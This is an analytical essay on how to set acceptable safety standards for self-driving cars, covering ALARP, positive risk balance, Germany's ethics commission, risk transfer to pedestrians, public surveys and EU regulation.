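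Like other software, a learned component needs to be tested again after an update. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a network changes its internal weights, so a developer who added construction workers to SMIRK's training data would have to retest it on all other pedestrians.

### A fixed limit and an obligation to improve

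Some safety researchers propose that a safety case for AI should satisfy two kinds of acceptance criteria. The developer must show, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate is within a fixed limit, and must also reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as the British ALARP rule requires.

Neither ALARP nor a fixed limit works well alone. A traffic-sign recognizer that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be far too dangerous for a car that relies on it. With only a fixed limit, a developer could stop as soon as the detector passed and leave an easy improvement undone. SMIRK's developers could have left its trouble with the construction worker unfixed, since the component met the 7% limit on average. Under ALARP, they should at least try adding more images of workers, which the simulator could generate with little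 effort.

The two criteria need different evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, the developer needs about 30,000 independent test encounters without a miss, none of which may have influenced the training. Evidence for ALARP comes from the development process, such as a record showing that the developers kept trying different training settings until the results stopped improving.

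A developer could abuse the ALARP half of this proposal. Engineers know little about which development measures make a learned component safer, or by how much, so a company could stop early and call every remaining measure impracticable. The fixed limit restricts the damage from this, provided someone outside the company has a say in setting it.

### Starting from the car's behaviour

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives carmakers a process for building learned components and monitoring them throughout their life. But according to Nolte and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle and written its safety requirements, and it provides no specific method for turning these into requirements for a component. The standard makes the work more systematic, but it doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

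Nolte and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should first specify how the vehicle must behave, whether or not it uses AI. Their example is a car approaching a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to stop. A detector that found every visible pedestrian would not prevent this, because the pedestrian is still hidden when the car has to slow down.

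A rough calculation shows what such a requirement could look like. Suppose someone might step out 10 m ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It can stop in time only if its speed v, in metres per second, satisfies:

0.5v + v² ÷ 14 ≤ 10

This gives a maximum speed of about 8.8 m/s, or 20 mph. The limit is the same whether the car uses a neural network or hand-written rules. Engineers can then work out what each component has to contribute. Here, the car has to recognize areas where someone could be hidden, so the training data for a learned component must include labeled examples of them.

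This approach can reveal missing requirements, such as the one for jaywalkers that Uber left out, but it helps less with setting numerical limits. Nolte and colleagues' example is hypothetical, and they describe their approach as a starting point. They say researchers still have to work out how to derive performance limits for AI components from the safety of the whole vehicle.

### What goes into a definition of quality

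For a learned component, a usable definition of quality needs more than an accuracy figure. A detector is good enough if, within stated ODD limits, its errors stay below a threshold for every group that matters, with worse errors counting for more, and if the developer can show this with a stated level of confidence. Each part of this definition combines things that engineers can measure with choices about design and judgements about what people ought to accept:

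| Element | Measurement | Engineering choice | Normative judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | How often the detector misses people, per image and per encounter | Whether to count images, runs of misses or collisions, and how closely a box must fit | Which harms should count |
| Threshold | The error rate achieved, and how errors affect collisions | How to divide the vehicle's permitted risk among its components | How much risk the vehicle may impose on people |
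| Subgroups | The error rate for each group | Which groups the test can distinguish, and how much data to collect on each | Which groups need their own limit, and whether gains for others can offset a higher risk to one of them |
| Severity weights | How badly people are hurt after each kind of error | Where to set the confidence cut-off, and whether to add an anomaly detector | How to compare harm to pedestrians with harm to passengers |
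| Confidence level | The confidence interval for a given set of tests | Which tests to run, and how to combine them with other evidence | How large a chance of approving a dangerous detector is acceptable |
| ODD limits | How performance changes with light, weather and speed | Where the system may operate, and how it notices that it has left those conditions | Whether a system may operate where it cannot protect some of the people present |

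## Germany's ethics rules and the dispute over average risk

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the national automobile club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. One of the commission's questions was whether safety gains for some people can make up for a higher risk to others. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules.

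### What the commission allowed

Under the rules, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Engineers now call this condition positive risk balance. If a car meets it, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" are no reason to keep the car off the road.

The commission accepted most of the "no perfect system" argument, but it did not conclude that less assurance is enough. It made public authorities responsible for safety and called for official licensing and monitoring. Manufacturers must keep observing and improving cars they have already delivered. They must also use every technical option to avoid dangerous situations, which can include restricting the cars to traffic they can handle. The commission allowed only unavoidable risks. Uber created an avoidable risk when it switched off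 the Volvo's emergency braking, so that risk would not qualify, however well the cars did on average.

The Ethics Commission left two large gaps. It wanted the cars to be statistically safer than human drivers but did not say how much safer. It also asked which methods would give reliable confidence that they were safer, but did not answer. The word "promises" makes it easy to overlook the question of confidence. In 2017 no company could have shown a lower death rate from its driving record, since by RAND's calculation that takes at least 275 million miles. An official would have had to decide how much other evidence was enough to make the promise believable.

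### Trading one person's safety for another's

The commission was much stricter about individual victims. In an unavoidable crash, a car may not select victims by age, gender or health, and its programmers may not offset one person's life against another's. People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

This reasoning follows a 2006 ruling in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent people on board as mere instruments. Programmers, however, write a car's software before anyone knows who will be in a crash. The commission therefore thought that programming a car to injure as few people as possible could be justified if it reduced the risk to "every single road user in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which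 harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. The commission still refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger.

The commission wrote the equal-measure condition for crash programming, and it would be too strict for deciding whether to allow a whole fleet. Seat belts would fail it because they don't protect pedestrians, yet few people think seat belts are unfair. Requiring only that nobody's risk goes up would be less strict, but it would still exclude some fleets that reduce total deaths.

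The commission also used airbags as a comparison. If an airbag inflates when it shouldn't and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, even though airbags save many lives. The manufacturer escapes liability only if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to reduce such risks. On this view, the manufacturer needs evidence that it took those precautions, and a good average safety record does not excuse it.

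### What positive risk balance compares

According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry in particular made positive risk balance its guide to acceptable safety. Before anyone can measure that balance, somebody has to choose which drivers, roads, vehicles and harms to compare.

Whether a self-driving car counts as safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drunk drivers do 2% of the driving and cause a quarter of the deaths. Sober drivers then have a death rate about 23% below the average. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold in RAND's permissive rule, would have a death rate about 18% higher than that of sober drivers. British law and the UN rules set their benchmarks above the average driver.

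Roads matter at least as much. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on safe roads and 2.5 on dangerous ones, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 1.5. A self-driving car that uses only the safe roads and has a rate of 1.0 looks a third safer than human drivers, but it is twice as deadly as they are on the same roads. Developers can avoid this error by comparing the car with human drivers inside the same ODD, if the ODD is clearly defined. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a 2024 seminar called poorly specified and inconsistent ODDs a critical issue.

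A new vehicle's other safety features can also make its driving software look safer than it is. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, while new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when the computer does. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than ordinary cars, although switching on its software makes the new car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

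There is even more room for choice in which harms to count. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, so a comparison of deaths and injuries would leave them out, even though delaying a fire engine puts people at risk. Companies can also leave out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. Koopman and Widen want self-driving cars to do better than human drivers both on the crashes they cause and on all crashes.

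The unit of comparison is also open to dispute. If self-driving cars are 10% safer per mile but so cheap that people travel 20% further by car, road deaths rise by 8%. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per capita. A reader commented under his essay that the extra trips also have value, and that society would not accept an enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways just to reduce crashes.

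### Several limits at once

Koopman and Widen keep positive risk balance, but only as one of six conditions that a car has to satisfy together. Each would exclude some cars that look good on average:

| Condition | A car or company that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, comparing like with like | A car that looks safe only because it drives on safer roads |
| No transfer of risk to vulnerable groups | A car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians |
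| Almost no negligent driving | A car that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but causes all the rest by rolling through stop signs |
| Conformity with industry safety standards | A car with a good early record whose maker never did a proper hazard analysis |
| No unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour | A car with few crashes that drives past stopped school buses |
| Fairness and accountability | A company that tests prototypes in poor districts, where injured people are likely to receive less compensation |

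Koopman describes this approach as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that meets every requirement instead of the one that scores best on a single scale. For example, people shut in a room need both air and water, and more air cannot make up for a lack of water. Koopman sees no reason to hold a car back for further improvement once it meets every condition, so his approach does not require perfection.

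The condition on negligence follows how the law treats people. A court may consider a driver's good record when sentencing, but not when deciding guilt. Koopman and Widen would hold computer drivers to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible for them. They also expect a car to drive defensively, for instance by not turning across the path of a speeding car on the assumption that the other car will slow down.

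A new fleet has no record that could show a low death rate, so regulators need other evidence, and conformity with safety standards can provide some. Koopman and Widen find it remarkable that carmakers, unlike companies in other life-critical industries, can put vehicles on American roads without following their own industry's safety standards. Following a standard requires a company to look for hazards systematically, which might have exposed the gap in Uber's handling of jaywalkers. It does not establish a failure rate, as the aviation engineers found with software.

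Each added condition gives a good car another way to fail. Suppose a regulator checks 20 groups of road users separately, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly finding an increase in risk. If the results are independent and nobody's risk has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Koopman's later wording, which requires "no substantive increase", reduces this problem. Regulators could also reduce it by naming the groups in advance.

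### When total deaths fall and pedestrian deaths rise

Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads. Tripling that gives 22,566 deaths, a little over half of the roughly 40,000 that now occur on those roads each year. Total deaths would fall sharply, but anyone who walked because they could not afford a robotaxi would be in much more danger.

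A less extreme example shows the drawback of a rule against risk transfer. Here are the yearly deaths with human drivers (rounded) and with two imaginary self-driving fleets that replace them. For simplicity, everyone who isn't a pedestrian counts as travelling in a vehicle.

| | Pedestrians | People in vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 7,500 | 32,500 | 40,000 |
| Fleet A | 9,000 | 19,000 | 28,000 |
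| Fleet B | 7,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 |

Both fleets have a positive risk balance. Someone who counts only total deaths would choose Fleet A, which reduces them by 30%. Koopman and Widen would reject it because pedestrian deaths rise by 20%, and would accept Fleet B. If these are the only choices, their rule leads to 3,000 more deaths a year than choosing Fleet A. Koopman more or less concedes this, writing that public acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other conditions.

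Another option is to give pedestrian deaths extra weight. Fleet B is then preferable if a pedestrian's death counts for more than 2.5 times a vehicle occupant's. Koopman objects to any such weighting because a large enough gain for one group can always outweigh another group's safety. But his own limit also implies a trade-off, since choosing Fleet B means accepting 5,000 more deaths among vehicle occupants to prevent 2,000 among pedestrians.

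Most people both walk and ride. If each person's risk is proportional to how much they do of each, someone who walks an average amount and rides at least a ninth as much as average is safer with Fleet A than with human drivers. So Fleet A could make most of the population safer. It would harm people who walk a lot and hardly ever ride, many of whom may be poor, and they would bear the extra risk for other people's benefit. Fleet A fails the looser version of the German condition, that nobody's risk may go up, because this minority's risk would.

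Experts advising the European Commission took the same side in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). They recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also suggested that self-driving cars should behave in ways that correct existing inequalities of risk. The present distribution of risk is not obviously fair, and a rule that only forbids making it worse would treat the 7,500 pedestrian deaths as an acceptable starting point.

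### Wider harms under the existing definitions

In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen argue that engineers also need new definitions. ISO 26262 limits harm to physical injury and links it to malfunctions, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine while working as designed presents no risk under that definition. Koopman and Widen propose defining risk in terms of losses, which can include injured animals and wider harm to society, and considering how important each loss is to the people affected.

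Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, reply that existing definitions are broad enough. The general risk management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Engineers can also keep defining risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm if they define harm as the violation of something that stakeholders value, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or respect for the law. Nolte and colleagues think that the added term "loss" mainly describes the effects of harm and complicates the vocabulary.

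For the fire engine, the dispute is mostly about words, because the developer has to count the harm either way. Koopman and Widen would record it as a loss to society, while Nolte and colleagues would record it as harm to mobility and perhaps to the life of the person waiting for help.

They differ more on what developers may do with the harms they have counted. Nolte and colleagues hold that people rank their values and that developers have to balance them. A car that never went faster than walking pace would hit almost nobody but would be nearly useless, so every developer gives up some safety for mobility. Under Koopman and Widen's conditions, developers may not make certain trades, such as giving up a pedestrian's safety for a passenger's. The two approaches are compatible if developers stay within those limits when balancing values, but someone still has to decide whose values count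 and where the limits are.

### Rules that demand zero risk

Developers have to balance safety against mobility, so Nolte and colleagues worry that laws defining safety in absolute terms, as the absence of any risk, could keep useful cars off the road. Engineers almost always use the word in a relative sense that tolerates some risk, but ordinary usage is closer to the absolute sense. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, defines safety as not being "in danger or at risk".

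Germany's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles can be read as allowing no risk, the usual risk, or only less than the usual risk. One provision states that the vehicles' operation must not endanger life and limb, and another requires officials to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Nobody can rule them out for any vehicle, so these provisions, taken literally, prohibit driverless cars. Elsewhere, the regulation accepts risk up to the level typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for tests that can show the cars are safer than human-driven ones.

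Nolte and colleagues do not show that this wording has blocked any particular car. They mention provisions that might allow a more sensible reading, although it could take a court case to settle whether they do. The Ethics Commission had avoided this problem by treating the complete prevention of harm as a long-term objective and making a positive risk balance the condition for a licence.

A requirement that nobody can meet may even weaken assurance, because officials who want to approve any car have to ignore it and decide by unwritten criteria. "No system is perfect" is a fair objection to such a rule, and the remedy is to set a limit that a car can meet and an outsider can check.

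### Who decides what is acceptable

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what kind of question acceptable safety is. One view treats it as a technical threshold. Companies come closest to this view when they present positive risk balance as the test, as Waymo and Cruise have done, according to Koopman and Widen. A fixed threshold is useful because the company knows what it must show, anyone with the data can check the result, and a regulator cannot easily change the requirement after one bad headline. But both imaginary fleets pass this test, and no further measurement could determine which is more acceptable. Even ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", so an engineer who follows it has to look outside engineering to decide which risks are unreasonable.

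On another view, acceptable safety is a normative judgement throughout. Koopman leans this way when he argues that stakeholders should have a say in the thresholds and also in how engineers define the metrics. Much of the support for this view comes from *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study of risk decisions that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study became the book *Acceptable risk* (Fischhoff, 1981).

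Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of deciding how much risk to accept, and found that each involved value judgements. Professionals who use their own judgement rely on a view, usually unstated, of how much money a little extra safety is worth. Formal methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, require a value for a life and often add up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The third method uses the risks that society already tolerates as a guide, which assumes that people chose those risks freely and that the result was fair. Positive risk balance is a method of this kind, as was the British regulators' derivation of 10<sup>−9</sup> from aviation's accident record.

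Some findings about safety are facts, not value judgements. SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of the close-range images, regardless of anyone's views on fairness. If people treated such findings as opinions about what is acceptable, a company with poor results could dismiss them as a difference in values.

Fischhoff and colleagues also pointed out that people accept options, with all their risks, costs and benefits, rather than risks alone, so what is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Fleet A might be acceptable if the only alternative is human driving, but much less so if Fleet B is available. People who make the "no perfect system" argument usually compare an imperfect car with imperfect human drivers. They leave out the same car after three more months of checking, or with one cheap fix, which is often the option critics want.

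In the third view, engineers measure the risk and legitimate institutions set the threshold. The Ethics Commission came close to this view, since it wanted public authorities to license the cars and left several policy choices to parliament. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar position on relaxing aviation's requirements.

In practice the division is hard to maintain. SMIRK's developers decided how many children to put in their data and which people the requirements would cover, and both decisions affected who would be safe. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. An institution can also lack independence. The German commission included executives from two carmakers, though it also included the head of the national federation of consumer organizations.

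Still, dividing the work seems the most defensible arrangement if engineers disclose the value judgements they make so that others can challenge them. Similarly, Nolte and colleagues recommend that regulators encourage developers to document their reasons for each trade-off between safety and other values.

### Is a failure acceptable because it is inevitable?

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, address a close relative of the "no perfect system" argument. They write about autonomous robots that go on learning after deployment, and by misalignment they mean behaviour that conflicts with human values. They argue that nobody can prevent it completely, because people disagree about values, values change, and developers may be unable to teach a robot all the exceptions. They then reject the easy conclusion: "misalignment is not acceptable simply because it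 is inevitable." It becomes acceptable only if the residual risk is limited, justified and open to revision.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. A low probability isn't enough when the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. A fairly frequent failure can be tolerable if people can contain and repair the damage. Small risks can also add up. Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether the people affected can get protection or redress. Public acceptance doesn't prove that a risk is justified, since people may accept a technology because they lack information or alternatives. Finally, someone must be able to revise the judgement when conditions change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that was once safe but now burns children in hotter summers.

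Much of this carries over to self-driving cars. Van Lier and colleagues would first try out their robots in places such as museums or hospitals, where the people affected are known and can help set the rules, and would allow them into homes only later. But pedestrians on a public street have no say in the rules, so the nearest equivalent for a robotaxi is a small fleet in an easy ODD, with a public authority representing people who never agreed to the trial.

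The test does answer the "no perfect system" argument. A company that admits its cars will sometimes fail still has to provide evidence that the harm is limited. Uber would have failed this part of the test in Tempe, where it had removed or weakened safeguards that could have limited the harm.

The test is less useful for deciding how much harm is too much. Van Lier and colleagues want developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, which is close to the British ALARP rule and equally open to dispute about what is reasonable. They would probably object to Fleet A because of who bears its risk, but someone who cares most about the 12,000 lives it saves each year could argue that those lives justify the risk. They also don't say who would oversee the process.

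The judgement must stay open to revision, but a company could also misuse this condition by launching early and promising to fix problems as they appear. Revising the judgement later comes too late for people already hurt, and it protects others only if officials learn about failures quickly, which they did not in Cruise's case.

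## Surveys of how safe the public wants self-driving cars to be

One way to give the people who bear a risk a say in the acceptance criterion is to survey them. Researchers have done this in several countries, and most of the answers are much stricter than RAND's permissive rule, which accepts self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average driver.

### What behaviour reveals about acceptable risk

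An older method was to look at the risks people already accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* that compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He assumed society had already found a roughly optimal balance between the two, so a new technology would be acceptable if it was no more dangerous than existing ones with similar benefits. For nuclear power, for example, his benchmark was the deaths connected with conventional electricity, about four a year for each million-kilowatt power station.

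Starr also found that, for the same benefit, people tolerated about 1,000 times as much risk when they chose an activity, such as skiing, as when others imposed the risk on them.

His first idea implies that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver should be acceptable, since it promises at least the same benefits, as Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. His second idea suggests a stricter standard, because a passenger gives up control of the car and a pedestrian never chose to be near it. But the factor of 1,000 can't simply be applied to self-driving cars, since human drivers already impose a great deal of risk on pedestrians.

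Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined Starr's relationships, and noted that researchers can also study such preferences through surveys.

### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed a convenience sample of 499 people in Tianjin, China, meaning whoever was easy to reach. About half judged the risks of human driving, and the rest judged a future in which self-driving cars did the everyday driving.

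Survey respondents read some road casualty statistics and then rated a series of death rates, from one person in 1,000 each year to one in 10 million, as impossible, hard, easy or fully possible to accept. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. A curve fitted to each group's answers gave the death rate that a given share of people would accept. For the same level of acceptance, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* (2018), this means preventing 75% to 80% of current road deaths.

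In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu called the result inconclusive and hoped to repeat the survey in other countries. The follow-up with Wang and Vincent added 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The ratio is easy to misread, because it compares what people said about one kind of car with what they said about the other. Neither figure is close to the real death rate:

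| Deaths per million people per year | Half would accept from human drivers | Half would accept from self-driving cars | Actual road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 2.2 | 85 |
| China | 2.1 | 0.5 | 188 |

A fleet four to five times as safe as actual Chinese traffic would still kill people at 75 to 94 times the rate that half of the respondents accepted. For 1.4 billion people, the rate they accepted is about 700 deaths a year, compared with more than 260,000 at the actual rate.

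Liu, Yang and Xu therefore proposed that a risk four to five times lower than that of human driving would be tolerable, and that one about a hundred times lower would be broadly acceptable. The first criterion applies the ratio to the risk of real traffic, on the grounds that people who want the benefits of cars tolerate more risk than they say they accept. This is plausible, but it again relies on Starr's assumption that tolerating a risk is a kind of approval.

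### Why the demands are so high

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it themselves. The first of their three studies used 1,745 people from a nationally representative survey. Only 11% said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and the median answer was 66%. If everyone drives about the same distance, accurate answers would average zero, with bad drivers giving negative numbers. But the scale didn't allow negative numbers, and most people can be somewhat safer than average if a few drunk or reckless drivers cause many of the crashes. The second study therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent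 claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although only half of drivers can be in the safer half.

People who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer. This makes some sense because a car only slightly safer than average would make an excellent driver less safe, as Bonnefon explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* Someone who wrongly believes they are an excellent driver will turn the car down for the same reason.

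But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. On average, people in the third study wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, but a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. They also told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed.

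People also react badly when something that is supposed to protect them causes harm. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Companies that advertise self-driving cars mainly as a safety improvement may face the same reaction when one of their cars kills somebody.

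### Some of the demand may be for better evidence

Respondents may also not believe the safety figures that researchers give them. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, each exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving taxi. Lower trust, rather than fear or dread, accounted for the difference.

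A person who doubts a safety claim has good reason to ask for a margin. Suppose a company claims that its car has a fraction x of the human death rate. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true and a 20% chance that the car is really four times as deadly as a human driver. For the expected risk to equal that of human driving:

0.8x + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so x = 0.25

This passenger wants the company to claim that its car is four times as safe as a human driver, just to expect the same risk as before. If an independent review raised their confidence in the claim to 95%, x would be about 0.84, and a claim that the car is 16% safer would be enough. The numbers are invented, and their match with the Tianjin result is a coincidence, but they illustrate how researchers can mistake distrust for a wish for extremely low risk in a survey. If distrust explains part of the demand, the public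 may want a safer car from a company that offers less evidence because no system is perfect.

### The British workshops

British officials have asked people about evidence as well as safety levels. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets "careful and competent" human drivers as the standard for self-driving cars, and the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops on what the public makes of that phrase. The workshops were in urban Leicester, the small city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants discussed crash statistics and scenarios and could question an expert.

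The share of participants who thought the benchmark was reasonable for self-driving cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. Support grew once the organizers explained, with a graph, that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one. Most participants thought the average driver was too low a standard.

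Participants disagreed on how much better the benchmark should be. One view in Stirling was that it should mean the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought half of all drivers already met it. So the 72.6% approved of a phrase they understood in different ways. The group was also small and not representative of the country, and the result partly measures how persuasive the organizers' explanation was.

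Participants described good driving by what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and rarely by crash rates. When they considered example crashes, they usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. But one non-driver in Leicester argued that since people give human drivers some leniency, automated cars should get "that same chance".

Participants were clearer about who should check the cars. When asked which information they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety data. They distrusted information directly from the companies, and nobody suggested that companies should set their own standards. Some also recognized that they would want much stronger proof before deployment than after it, once the cars were familiar. This preference is nearly the opposite of launching with less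 evidence and collecting the rest on the road.

### How a higher standard affects support

The British consultancy DG Cities, which helped run the workshops, had already surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that only 3.7% would use a self-driving car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about 75% for a much safer one. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), acknowledged that a higher standard could win more support but proposed that self-driving cars be as safe as a careful and competent driver.

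DG Cities got a much more favourable answer when it asked about the country as a whole. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that support for widespread use rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if the cars reduced deaths and serious injuries by just 5%. This isn't directly comparable with the 11% of Americans who would ride in a car that was 10% safer, because supporting a technology is different from riding in it, and the 5% refers to national casualties rather than the safety of each car. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving, they would have to be 50% safer than the drivers they replaced to cut national casualties by 5%.

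DG Cities' *Is it possible to shift public opinion on automated cars?* explains that the study was part of a government-funded project with industry partners, which aimed to bring self-driving vehicles to market. The project was looking for ways to increase acceptance and didn't set out to test whether the public should accept the cars, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Polls in 2026

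The most recent large poll, from November 2026, covers eight countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Crashes may not be the main reason. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that job losses are their greatest fear. Most Londoners are uncomfortable with the cars too, but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

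Most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in a university survey were sceptical of robotaxis' safety, even though Waymo operates there, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 5% had recently used a robotaxi service, so few were judging from experience.

### Acceptance and acceptability

These surveys measure acceptance, meaning whether people would use the cars or put up with them. Mawakana's prediction that society will accept a death is also about acceptance. Acceptability is a judgement about whether people ought to tolerate the risk, and it has to be justified by considerations such as who benefits, who gets hurt and what the alternatives are.

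People can accept a risk that they would reject if they knew more about it. A San Franciscan who saw only the shortened crash video that Cruise gave journalists might have been content to keep the robotaxis on the street, but that would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

The public can also reject cars that would save lives. At the rates RAND used, replacing all American driving with cars that were 10% safer would save about 3,300 lives a year. If only the 11% who said they would ride in such cars switched, and they drove an average amount, the cars would save about 360. Underestimating the danger of driving today can contribute to this rejection. In the DG Cities survey, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. *Risk within reason* argues more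 broadly that society overreacts to the uncertain risks of new technologies and does too little about familiar ones such as driving.

Still, refusing self-driving cars isn't always a mistake. People may care about being in control, or about whether a risk falls on those who get no benefit from it, and correcting their statistics wouldn't change that. They do need a justification for preventing others from using robotaxis, but not for declining to ride in one themselves.

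### How much weight surveys should have

Surveys are a poor way to choose the number in an acceptance criterion. The same answers from Tianjin could support a death rate four times lower than today's or several hundred times lower, depending on what they are compared with. The questions are also hypothetical, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people's actual behaviour could differ substantially from their answers. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

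Surveys are more useful for finding out what the criterion should cover and who should check it. The British participants gave reasons for objecting to the average driver as a benchmark and to companies assessing themselves, and they maintained these objections in discussion with an expert present. Views like these deserve more weight than a first reaction to an unfamiliar question, and a regulator that departs from them should explain why. Regulators can also use surveys to predict how likely a backlash is and how many people will use the cars, which affects how many lives the cars save.

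A national average can hide disagreement between people who benefit and people who mainly bear the risk. In the workshops, most drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. If people voted between the two imaginary fleets in the previous section, a majority might well choose Fleet A and outvote those who walk a lot and rarely ride, whose risk would go up.

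## British, European and UN rules: writing the standard into law

Regulators have to put the standard into words that manufacturers can follow and officials can check. The EU did this in 2022. A UN forum followed in June 2026, and Britain published a draft the same month. All three accept that automated cars will sometimes crash, but they set the limit in different ways and ask for different evidence.

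### The EU's definition and its number

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This standard is slightly weaker than a positive risk balance, because it accepts a car exactly as dangerous as a human-driven one in the same conditions.

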